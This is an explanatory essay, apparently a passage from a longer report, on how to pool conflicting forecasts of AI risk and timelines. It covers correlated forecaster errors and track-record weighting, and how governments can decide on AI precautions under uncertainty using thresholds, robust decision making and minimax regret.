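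When forecasts of the danger from AI conflict, the method of combining them can matter more than the choice of forecasters. If one person says 95% and another says one in a million, the mean is 47.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. A reader who thinks one of them has the right theory should use the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes sense only if the sceptic has evidence strong enough to justify one in a million, and it is hard to believe that anyone has such evidence on this subject.

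### When to extremize

Extremizing assumes that the forecasters know different things. If three people each start at even odds and each find a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, each will forecast 67%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds, 2 × 2 × 2, and forecast 89%. The geometric mean of the three forecasts is 67%, and raising its odds to the power 3 gives 89%. If all three people had read the same piece of evidence, 67% would already be right and the power should be 1.

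People who combine forecasts rarely know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives guarantees that hold without this knowledge, for forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. With three experts, trusting one at random achieves at least a third of the improvement that full information would bring. Averaging their forecasts guarantees 52%, and averaging and then extremizing by a suitable factor guarantees about 60%. The proof assumes that each additional expert's information adds less than the previous one's.

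They move the average away from the prior, meaning what people would have expected before hearing the experts. That is often a long way from 50%. If the prior for the worked example were 10%, the pooled 18.6% would be a rise, and extremizing should push it higher:

new odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)^1.5

This comes to about 25%, compared with 9.8% when pushing away from even odds. So a reader who extremizes a forecast about AI needs a prior, and forecasters disagree about the prior as much as about anything else. She would probably do better not to extremize the pooled odds.

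Sometimes no pooling rule can recover what a group of experts collectively knows. Neyman and Roughgarden describe two experts who each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and must estimate a quantity that is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Each expert's best forecast is one half, and any combination of their forecasts is also one half. If they shared their digits, they would know the answer.

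### What published comparisons found

The mean forecast's Brier score always equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. In the worked example, the variance is 0.083. If the event doesn't happen, the three forecasters average 0.177 and the mean forecast scores 0.094. If it does, they average 0.563 and the mean forecast scores 0.481. This relationship doesn't always hold for the median or the geometric mean of odds.

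*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the mean of several forecasts can't score worse than those forecasts do on average, but warns that a single forecast can still beat it. Here the 2% forecaster would score 0.0004 if the event didn't happen. The paper nevertheless prefers averaging in log-odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, because it worked better in practice. One reason is that the system records a failed run as 50%, which distorts an average of log-odds less than an average of probabilities.

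No single way of combining forecasts does best in every test on real questions. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts did about equally well at combining ten AI forecasts on each of 1,610 questions, and all three did far better than a single forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used data from forecasting tournaments, the median generally beat the mean. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the mean beat the geometric mean and every rule of that family applied to odds, unless one could pick out the best experts in advance, in which case a rule based on odds did better.

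These results mostly come from questions on which the rules nearly agree. For example, forecasts of 30%, 40% and 60% have a mean of 43.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 43.0%. To test which rule is better, we would need many extreme, widely scattered forecasts and would have to know which of the extreme forecasters were right, so nobody can run that test for extinction or an industrial revolution driven by AI.

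### How many independent forecasters there are

Pooling cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share, which is why the median forecast in the 2022 tournament still underestimated AI.

A short calculation shows how much sharing matters. Let each forecaster's error have variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

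v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent forecasters would have r = 0, and m of them would bring the variance down to v/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants. With r = 0.5 they count as 169/85, or about two.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 169 forecasters | Upper limit |
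|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 169 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, the effective number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1/r, however large the crowd. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

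Measured correlations are often high. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) studied US economists' quarterly forecasts of growth and inflation since 1968. Adding more economists to the average helped little after the first five to ten. The squared error of the average levelled off at about 80% of a single economist's for growth and about 60% for inflation. By the formula above, these figures imply correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, so averaging any number of such economists would reduce error less than averaging two independent ones.

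Epidemiologists faced the same limit during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 among the errors of models that predicted American cases. Most of the modellers used similar methods and the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The official combined forecast, which drew on dozens of models, beat the best single model by only 1%, but its error was 34% below that of a naive forecast, compared with 13% for the median model. Nobody knew in advance which model would be best, so pooling was still the sensible choice.

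AI forecasters may be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation at 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster.

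That overstates the case a little. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models are forecasting the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50%, so their errors would match every time even though neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes. But the models also shared a fault by giving too high a probability to "yes".

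A forecaster who makes different mistakes from the rest can improve a pool more than a slightly better one who makes the same mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this when they combined AI models' forecasts on Metaculus questions. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the strongest combinations because its predictions had less in common with those of other leading models.

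People who forecast AI read the same METR charts, follow the same few writers and often know one another, so their errors may be correlated. If the errors of the 2,778 AI researchers in the survey have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their forecasts is only about as informative as the average of 3.3 independent forecasts.

One method, which Dudley and Eisenberg suggest for disease models, is to combine similar forecasts first and then combine the group results. For example, nine employees of one AI company might each give an event an 80% chance, while an economist gives it 10% and a superforecaster 15%. The mean of all eleven forecasts is 68%. Counting the nine employees as one forecaster lowers it to 35%. But the economist and the superforecaster may also think alike, and counting them as one group raises the mean to 46%. The method makes explicit the reader's assumptions about who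 copies whom, and she still has to defend them.

### Weighting by record

Equal weights make sense when the reader knows nothing about who is better. Once some events have resolved, she can shift weight toward the forecasters who expected them:

new weight of A / new weight of B = old ratio × (probability A gave to what happened / probability B gave to it)

Suppose forecaster A gave each of three events a 60% chance, forecaster B gave each a 20% chance, and all three happened. If the events were independent, A gave the whole set a 0.6³, or 21.6%, chance and B gave it 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the evidence favours A by 27 to 1. If the first event made the other two certain, A gave the set a 60% chance and B gave it 20%, so the evidence favours A by only 3 to 1.

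Someone who began by trusting A and B equally should now give A 96% of the weight in the independent case and 75% in the other. If A then gives a new event a 70% chance and B gives it 10%, the weighted mean is 68% in the first case and 55% in the second, compared with 40% under equal weights.

Most sets of results lie between the two cases. Three benchmark scores from the same year, for example, all depend partly on the pace of AI that year. As a rough rule, the reader can apply the formula for the effective number to the events. Three events with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent events, which gives a ratio of 3^1.5, or about 5 to 1.

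With enough results, a computer can learn good weights. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench, each time leaving out the strongest forecaster in the group. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest forecaster, compared with 6% for a simple mean. Adding a third, fourth or fifth forecaster brought no consistent gain. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Peng and colleagues used the test results to decide which forecaster was strongest and which pairs to try.

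Their weights rested on at least 500 resolved questions for every group. Forecasters of transformative AI have a few dozen at most, many of which moved together. With so little data, learned weights can easily reflect luck rather than skill. Economists call this difficulty the forecast combination puzzle, because simple averages keep performing surprisingly well against more complex methods that should beat them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* also found that it was harder to improve on the median of 30 forecasts than on their mean by keeping only the 20 or 10 that looked best.

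Forecasters' track records can change their relative weights only if they disagreed on questions that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-range risk, so weighting them by accuracy would barely change their pooled estimate of extinction risk.

### One confident forecaster against a crowd

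These rules suggest how much weight to give someone like Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of something most forecasters doubt. If nine people each put the chance of an event at 10% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the mean is 18.5%. But if the nine people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.8 independent forecasters. A dissenter whose reasoning is separate from theirs should then get a weight of 1 in 2.8, or 36%, which raises the pooled forecast to 40%.

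That is generous to the dissenter, because it assumes she forecasts as well as the others. People notice the most extreme forecaster, and in a large enough group someone will be extreme by mistake. A reader who found her because her forecast was so extreme should start from the 18.5% and ask for her track record.

In the next table, the dissenter starts with a weight of 10%. Each success is an event that she gave a 60% chance and the crowd gave a 20% chance.

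| Her record | Her weight | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18.5% |
| Three successes that were in effect one | 25% | 31% |
| Two independent successes | 50% | 52.5% |
| Three independent successes | 75% | 74% |
| Four independent successes | 90% | 86.5% |

Four successes are enough for her view to dominate if the events are independent, she committed to her forecasts in advance, and the forecasts follow from the theory in question. Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad was a success of this kind on the speed of AI progress. It is only weak evidence for his claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because many people who reject that claim also expected fast progress.

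Inside information can also justify a large weight with no record at all, but only on the questions it bears on.

### Leaving room for a wrong model

A forecaster should allow for a flaw in her own argument by using the same weighted average that a reader uses for someone else's. The table gives her overall forecast when she would assign a probability of 95% if the argument were sound and b without the argument.

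| Chance the argument is wrong | b = 10% | b = 30% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

Even a small doubt about an argument limits how confident a forecaster can be in its conclusion. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening if her argument for it is wrong. To report 95% overall, she can allow at most a 6% chance that the argument is wrong, even if the event is certain when the argument is right. Few arguments about unprecedented events deserve that much trust. Brier's weather forecasters were overconfident about rain even though they found out every day whether they had been right.

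People often set b, the probability that a conclusion is true if the argument for it fails, to zero without noticing. They find a flaw in the argument for catastrophe and conclude that there will be no catastrophe, or find a flaw in the argument for abundance and conclude that AI will disappoint. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so b should be the probability the forecaster would have given the conclusion had she never heard the argument.

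Allowing for error also raises low forecasts. In the worked example, if each of the three forecasters admits a 20% chance of being wrong and falls back on 30% in that case, their forecasts become 62%, 22% and 7.6%. The mean hardly changes, at 30.5%, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 18.6% to 25%. Much of the difference between the two rules comes from forecasts that are too extreme, and it shrinks once forecasters allow for error.

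A reader should adjust a forecast for the forecaster's fallibility and other people's opinions only once. Some people publish what their model implies, while others publish what they believe after making this adjustment. If a forecaster has already lowered an estimate from 99% to 80% for these reasons, the reader shouldn't lower it again.

### A number nobody believes

Critics of pooling object that it can produce a probability that no informed person believes. None of the three forecasters in the worked example believes 30.7%. One has a theory on which the event is likely, and another has a theory on which it is nearly impossible. Averaging their forecasts doesn't produce a new theory that would justify the pooled figure.

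The combined figure is still useful for decisions. If two equally good doctors disagree about a patient's lump, one sure that it is harmless and the other sure that it is cancer, she should plan as though the chance of cancer were about 50%. Neither doctor believes that number, but it reflects her uncertainty, and she would be foolish to plan as though either doctor were certainly right.

The objection is more serious when people pool forecasts for each step of an argument separately. For example, two forecasters might each give a probability that powerful AI arrives soon and a probability that it goes well if it does.

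| | Arrives soon | Goes well if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Multiplying the forecasters' average answers to the two questions gives 25%, but averaging their individual conclusions gives 41%. If one of the forecasters is right, the combined answer should be 41%, because the 25% comes from a pair of answers that neither forecaster gave. Surveys usually publish a separate median for each question, so a reader who multiplies the medians makes the same mistake. The rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050 calculated from LEAP's two medians has this weakness. Survey organizers can avoid the problem by combining each person's answers before pooling across people.

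An analyst should also evaluate a policy under each theory before averaging the results. Suppose that on one theory a law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, and on another it would raise the risk from 1% to 2%. Someone who trusts the theories equally should then expect the law to cut the risk from 20.5% to 11%. An official who sees only the pooled 20.5% can't tell that the law would raise the risk on one theory, or look for a version that would lower it on both.

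A forecast pooled from incompatible theories is also less stable than it looks. If an event has a 95% chance under one theory and a 5% chance under another, weighting the theories equally gives a pooled forecast of 50%. If a test then produces a result that had a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, the weights shift to 9 to 1 and the pooled forecast rises to 86%. A forecaster who says 50% because the evidence within a single theory is balanced might move by only a few points after the same result. Anyone who publishes a pooled forecast should therefore publish the separate forecasts too, so that readers can see which result would change it.

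## What to do when the probability stays uncertain

People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do, because a decision usually depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction r of a possible loss L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth taking when

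p > C / (r × L)

Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Suppose one official trusts the experts' figure and another trusts the superforecasters'. They are considering three precautions against a loss of 1,000 units, and each precaution would remove 10% of the danger.

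| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Official at 3% | Official at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Takes it | Takes it |
| 1 | 1% | Takes it | Refuses it |
| 10 | 10% | Refuses it | Refuses it |

The officials need to argue about the forecast only when the precaution costs 1. Even then, if the experts are right, refusing the precaution gives up a saving of 3 to avoid a cost of 1, a net loss of 2, whereas if the superforecasters are right, taking it loses only 0.62. Someone who thinks there is more than about a 24% chance that the experts' figure is the right one should therefore take the precaution.

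The threshold depends on r as much as on C, and r is often just as uncertain as p. If each precaution removed only 1% of the danger, every threshold would rise tenfold, and the officials would disagree about the cheapest precaution instead. If restricting AI development would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, r is negative, and no probability would justify the restriction.

Optimistic forecasts raise the expected loss from a delay. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would lose 2 units of benefit if AI goes well and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives a good outcome a 75% chance should expect to lose 1.5 units, which makes the threshold 1.5%. Someone who gives it a 20% chance should expect to lose 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. Two people with the same estimate of the danger can therefore disagree about a delay because one is more hopeful about the benefits.

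### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases in which people can't agree on the probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. People who distrust the prediction end up arguing about it instead of the plan, and people who trust it too much choose a plan that fails if the future turns out differently.

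In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, looking for the combinations in which it fails. The people responsible for the decision change the plan to deal with those failures, and the analysts test it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

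The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, tried this with RAND in 2007. Its existing plan relied on a large increase in groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. The high costs appeared only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

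The agency could keep the same first steps but compare supply with demand every five years and adjust the plan if the gap grew too large. That change cut the number of high-cost cases from 120 to about 30. Expanding recycling and storing more water from wet years cut it to 25, and the agency chose that version. Lempert and colleagues report that customers who doubted climate change also supported the plan, since they didn't have to accept a climate forecast to see why it made sense.

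Their other example is a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew it and wanted to know if it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it, though the claim that RAND's analysis contributed significantly comes from the people who did it.

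The forum post *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using these methods for AI. One obstacle is that nobody has a model of how AI policies lead to good or bad outcomes that is comparable to the water agency's working model of how rainfall becomes supply. A government can still use a rough version of these methods by listing a few very different futures and checking how each policy would do in them.

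### Minimax regret

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows invented results on a common scale, with regrets in brackets. Under "prepare and watch", a government hires people who can test AI systems, tracks what the systems can do, and has restrictions ready to impose if they become dangerous.

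| Policy | Fast and good | Fast and bad | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 100 (0) | −100 (100) | 20 (0) | 100 |
| Prepare and watch | 95 (5) | −40 (40) | 18 (2) | 40 |
| Strict limits now | 40 (60) | 0 (0) | 5 (15) | 60 |

The rule picks "prepare and watch", which is not the best policy in any one future. A government that cared only about the worst case would choose strict limits, and one that planned only for the best case would take no precautions.

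The same table can show which beliefs would justify each policy. Anyone who puts the chance of the fast and bad future between 8% and 24% should choose "prepare and watch", whatever they think about the other two futures. An optimist can reach the same choice. On Amodei's 75–25 split from 2025, the average result is 50 with no precautions, 61 with preparation and 30 with strict limits.

Minimax regret has two serious faults. It doesn't use probabilities, so the answer would be the same if everyone agreed that the fast and bad future had a one-in-a-million chance. The choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody takes. Suppose a worldwide ban on AI would score 60 in the fast and bad future and −50 in the others. Its largest regret is 150, so it isn't chosen. But the best result in the fast and bad future is now 60, which raises the largest regret of "prepare and watch" to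 100 and leaves that of strict limits at 60. Under the rule, the government should then switch from "prepare and watch" to strict limits, even though it has rejected the ban.

Robust decision making is less rigid, but Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, doubt that it avoids probabilities as fully as its supporters suggest. Its developers call a plan robust if it has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, and they apparently leave each user to decide what counts as small. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask what it means for one plan to succeed in more futures than another. Cutting the failures from 120 cases to 30 is impressive only if the cases are about equally likely, or at least if the remaining 30 aren't the most likely ones. An analyst who imagined 150 futures with fast AI progress and 50 with slow progress would favour different policies from one who reversed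 the numbers.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that analysts can compare plans across many probability distributions instead of many futures. There may be no single correct distribution, so counting distributions doesn't have to mean assigning each one a probability. They aren't sure this reply works, and they think it can't justify counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

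They add that the method is too new to have a record on long-range decisions. Even the water analysis covers only the years to 2030. The method is most clearly useful for finding out how a plan could fail, which doesn't require probabilities. Choosing between two plans that fail in different futures still requires some view of which futures are more likely.

### Advice for governments on AI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI in their review for RAND. They advise governments to treat AI forecasts as military planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle, and they don't wait for everyone to agree on its probability. Language models did most of the drafting of the review, so it is more useful as an organised account of common views than as independent support for them.

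The review recommends different timing for different policies. Measures against dangerous abilities should respond to what AI can do in tests before companies release it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue even when forecast timelines change, because stopping and starting wastes money. Help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to build the programmes in advance because new unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to set up.

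Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide beforehand which events should make them reconsider. Examples are an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AI is decades away.

They warn against tying automatic responses to such events. AI systems have passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People rarely agree in advance on what a milestone will mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. But a trigger that leads only to a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could commit to something between the two, such as holding a public review within 60 days and either acting or explaining why it has not.

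Triggers also need someone to measure them. AI companies are in the best position to know how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share this for fear of competitors and regulators. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how hard it is to get this information. An outsider would struggle to tell whether AI was doing more than 50% of the research at any company.

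### Hedging across timelines

Ord's argument for broad timelines leads him to a similar conclusion about planning. In his Forethought essay, he recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. That means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify.

Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and work aimed at it would do three times as much good if arrival is early as work aimed at late arrival would do if arrival is late. The weights are then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, so that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, the best split is proportional to these weights, and 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the budget should go to early arrival.

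Ord thinks people who work on AI safety may have gone too far in this direction. They hear many calls for work that assumes very short timelines and few for projects that take years to have an effect, such as starting a research field, writing a book or finishing a PhD. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, the book keeps 80% of its value. A quick project is better only if it is worth more than 80% of what the book would be worth without that risk.

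The discount is much larger for people with faster timelines. Someone who moved from 20% to 43% after METR's November report, as in the earlier example, should value the same book at 57%. Ord also sees a reason to prefer quick work, because few people work on AI safety now and more probably will later, so effort today goes further. Taking everything together, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays the best about half the time.

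His examples of slow projects that succeeded include Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. These are successes he remembers, and a list of slow projects that came to nothing would be much longer. His examples show that such projects can be worth a lot, but not how often they are.

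Planning for late arrival also means planning for changed circumstances. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies may have changed, and that American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. A policy that depends on the cooperation of today's leading companies may work well in 2028 but be useless in 2035.

### Where the advice conflicts

Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. The threshold formula shows what this demands. Let B be the benefits that a policy brings even if there was never any danger:

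p > (C − B) / (r × L)

Suppose an office that tests AI systems costs 1 and brings benefits worth 0.8 by making products more reliable. The probability needed to justify the office drops from 1% to 0.2%, so the officials who estimate the probability at 3% and 0.38% now both support it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for such benefits to at least equal the cost, which lowers the threshold to zero and makes the forecast irrelevant.

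All of these writers could support such an office if its side benefits were large enough. Sarma and colleagues say that technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of trends and international forums are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond more quickly to new evidence, which requires people who understand it.

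They disagree about precautions that help only if the danger is real. The least costly precaution in the first table has a cost of 0.1 and no side benefits. Both officials would adopt it, but it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Insurance fails the same test, because a household whose house never burns down would have been better off without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that insurers know how often houses burn down, and that a government shouldn't impose costs on people because of a 0.38% probability that nobody can justify. Aryeh Englander, the reader who questioned their confidence that restrictions would backfire, also asked for the opposite, that policies be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A policy that passes both tests can't be very cheap and weak, or very costly.

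Sarma and colleagues go further on security. They think governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability is far worse than building a testing programme too early. But they see that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Rules that come too soon can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can prevent research whose value nobody will ever measure. They resolve the conflict by looking for actions useful in every scenario, but this approach doesn't help when those actions are not enough.

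Strict limits on AI development are the hardest case. Suppose they would cost 100 and remove 80% of a loss of 1,000, which makes the threshold 12.5%. The officials at 3% and 0.38% would refuse the limits, and Yudkowsky would accept them. Amodei's 25% is also above the threshold, but he opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first. He is in effect claiming that a pause would remove less than 80% of the loss, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about how well a pause would work as well as about the danger.

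Whether people can undo a measure matters as much as the burden it imposes. A government can lift a temporary limit, though companies and research groups that closed in the meantime may not return. Allowing open release can be harder to reverse, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor count a ban on open release as a burden on the people who use open models, and Sarma and colleagues add that barriers to open models concentrate power in a few companies. A short delay for testing before release imposes less of that burden than a ban and still lets the government decide later whether to allow release.

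### The cost of waiting

Governments often prefer to wait for better evidence. That evidence may show that a precaution is unnecessary, but the danger may arrive first. Suppose an official thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. She is considering the precaution that costs 1 and removes 10% of a loss of 1,000. Delaying it by a year would lose a tenth of its protection.

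| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 0.69 |
| Wait a year, certain to learn which figure is right | 0.85 |
| Wait a year, with an even chance of learning | 0.69 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.52 |
| Start now, learn in a year, and cancel if the risk is 0.38% | 0.97 |

Waiting beats acting at once only if the official is more likely than not to get her answer within the year. It is also worse than acting at once if a year's delay forfeits much more of the protection. If the delay forfeits 30% instead of 10%, the gain from waiting is only 0.55, even if she is certain to learn the answer. A precaution that she can cancel is worth starting even when she expects good evidence soon. The last row assumes that she can pay gradually and has spent only a tenth of the price when she cancels.

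Good evidence about AI risk may not come soon. Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines will very likely last until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible. Sarma and colleagues also expect the disagreement to last until events settle it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even the best question the two groups found would have narrowed the gap between them by only about 5%, which supports these views.

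Governments that start preparing now may still be too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that much of the preparation they recommend won't be ready in time if the AI company leaders who expect human-level AI by 2029 are right. A testing programme that takes four years to build would be useful in most scenarios but not the fastest ones, so governments have reason to begin with measures that work within months, such as agreements that let their staff test unreleased models.

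### Choosing a convenient forecast

When experts disagree widely, almost any belief about AI has some expert support. Ord worries that ministers will use this to justify believing whichever timeline they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that credible. It probably won't erupt, but she still needs an evacuation plan.

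A minister makes the same mistake if he quotes Amodei's 75% chance of a very good result as a reason to take no precautions and ignores the 25% chance of a very bad one. A minister reluctant to spend money may quote Narayanan and Kapoor on slow change and overlook their support for testing. A campaigner for strict limits can be just as selective by quoting the fastest timelines and the highest estimates of danger as though nobody doubted them.

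A worker who stops saving for retirement because she expects AI to make everyone rich soon is counting on both an early arrival and a good outcome. Ord's distribution gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2031, and even if it has, it may not make her rich. A real chance of abundance could justify saving a little less, but saving nothing makes sense only if she is almost certain of becoming rich.

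An official can protect herself from this by working out the threshold before she looks at the forecasts. She would write down what a precaution costs, how much of the danger it would remove and how bad the loss would be, then calculate the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. If the threshold is 1% and the forecasts run from 0.38% to 25%, she can't refuse the precaution by citing the lowest forecast unless she explains why it deserves so much more weight than the others.
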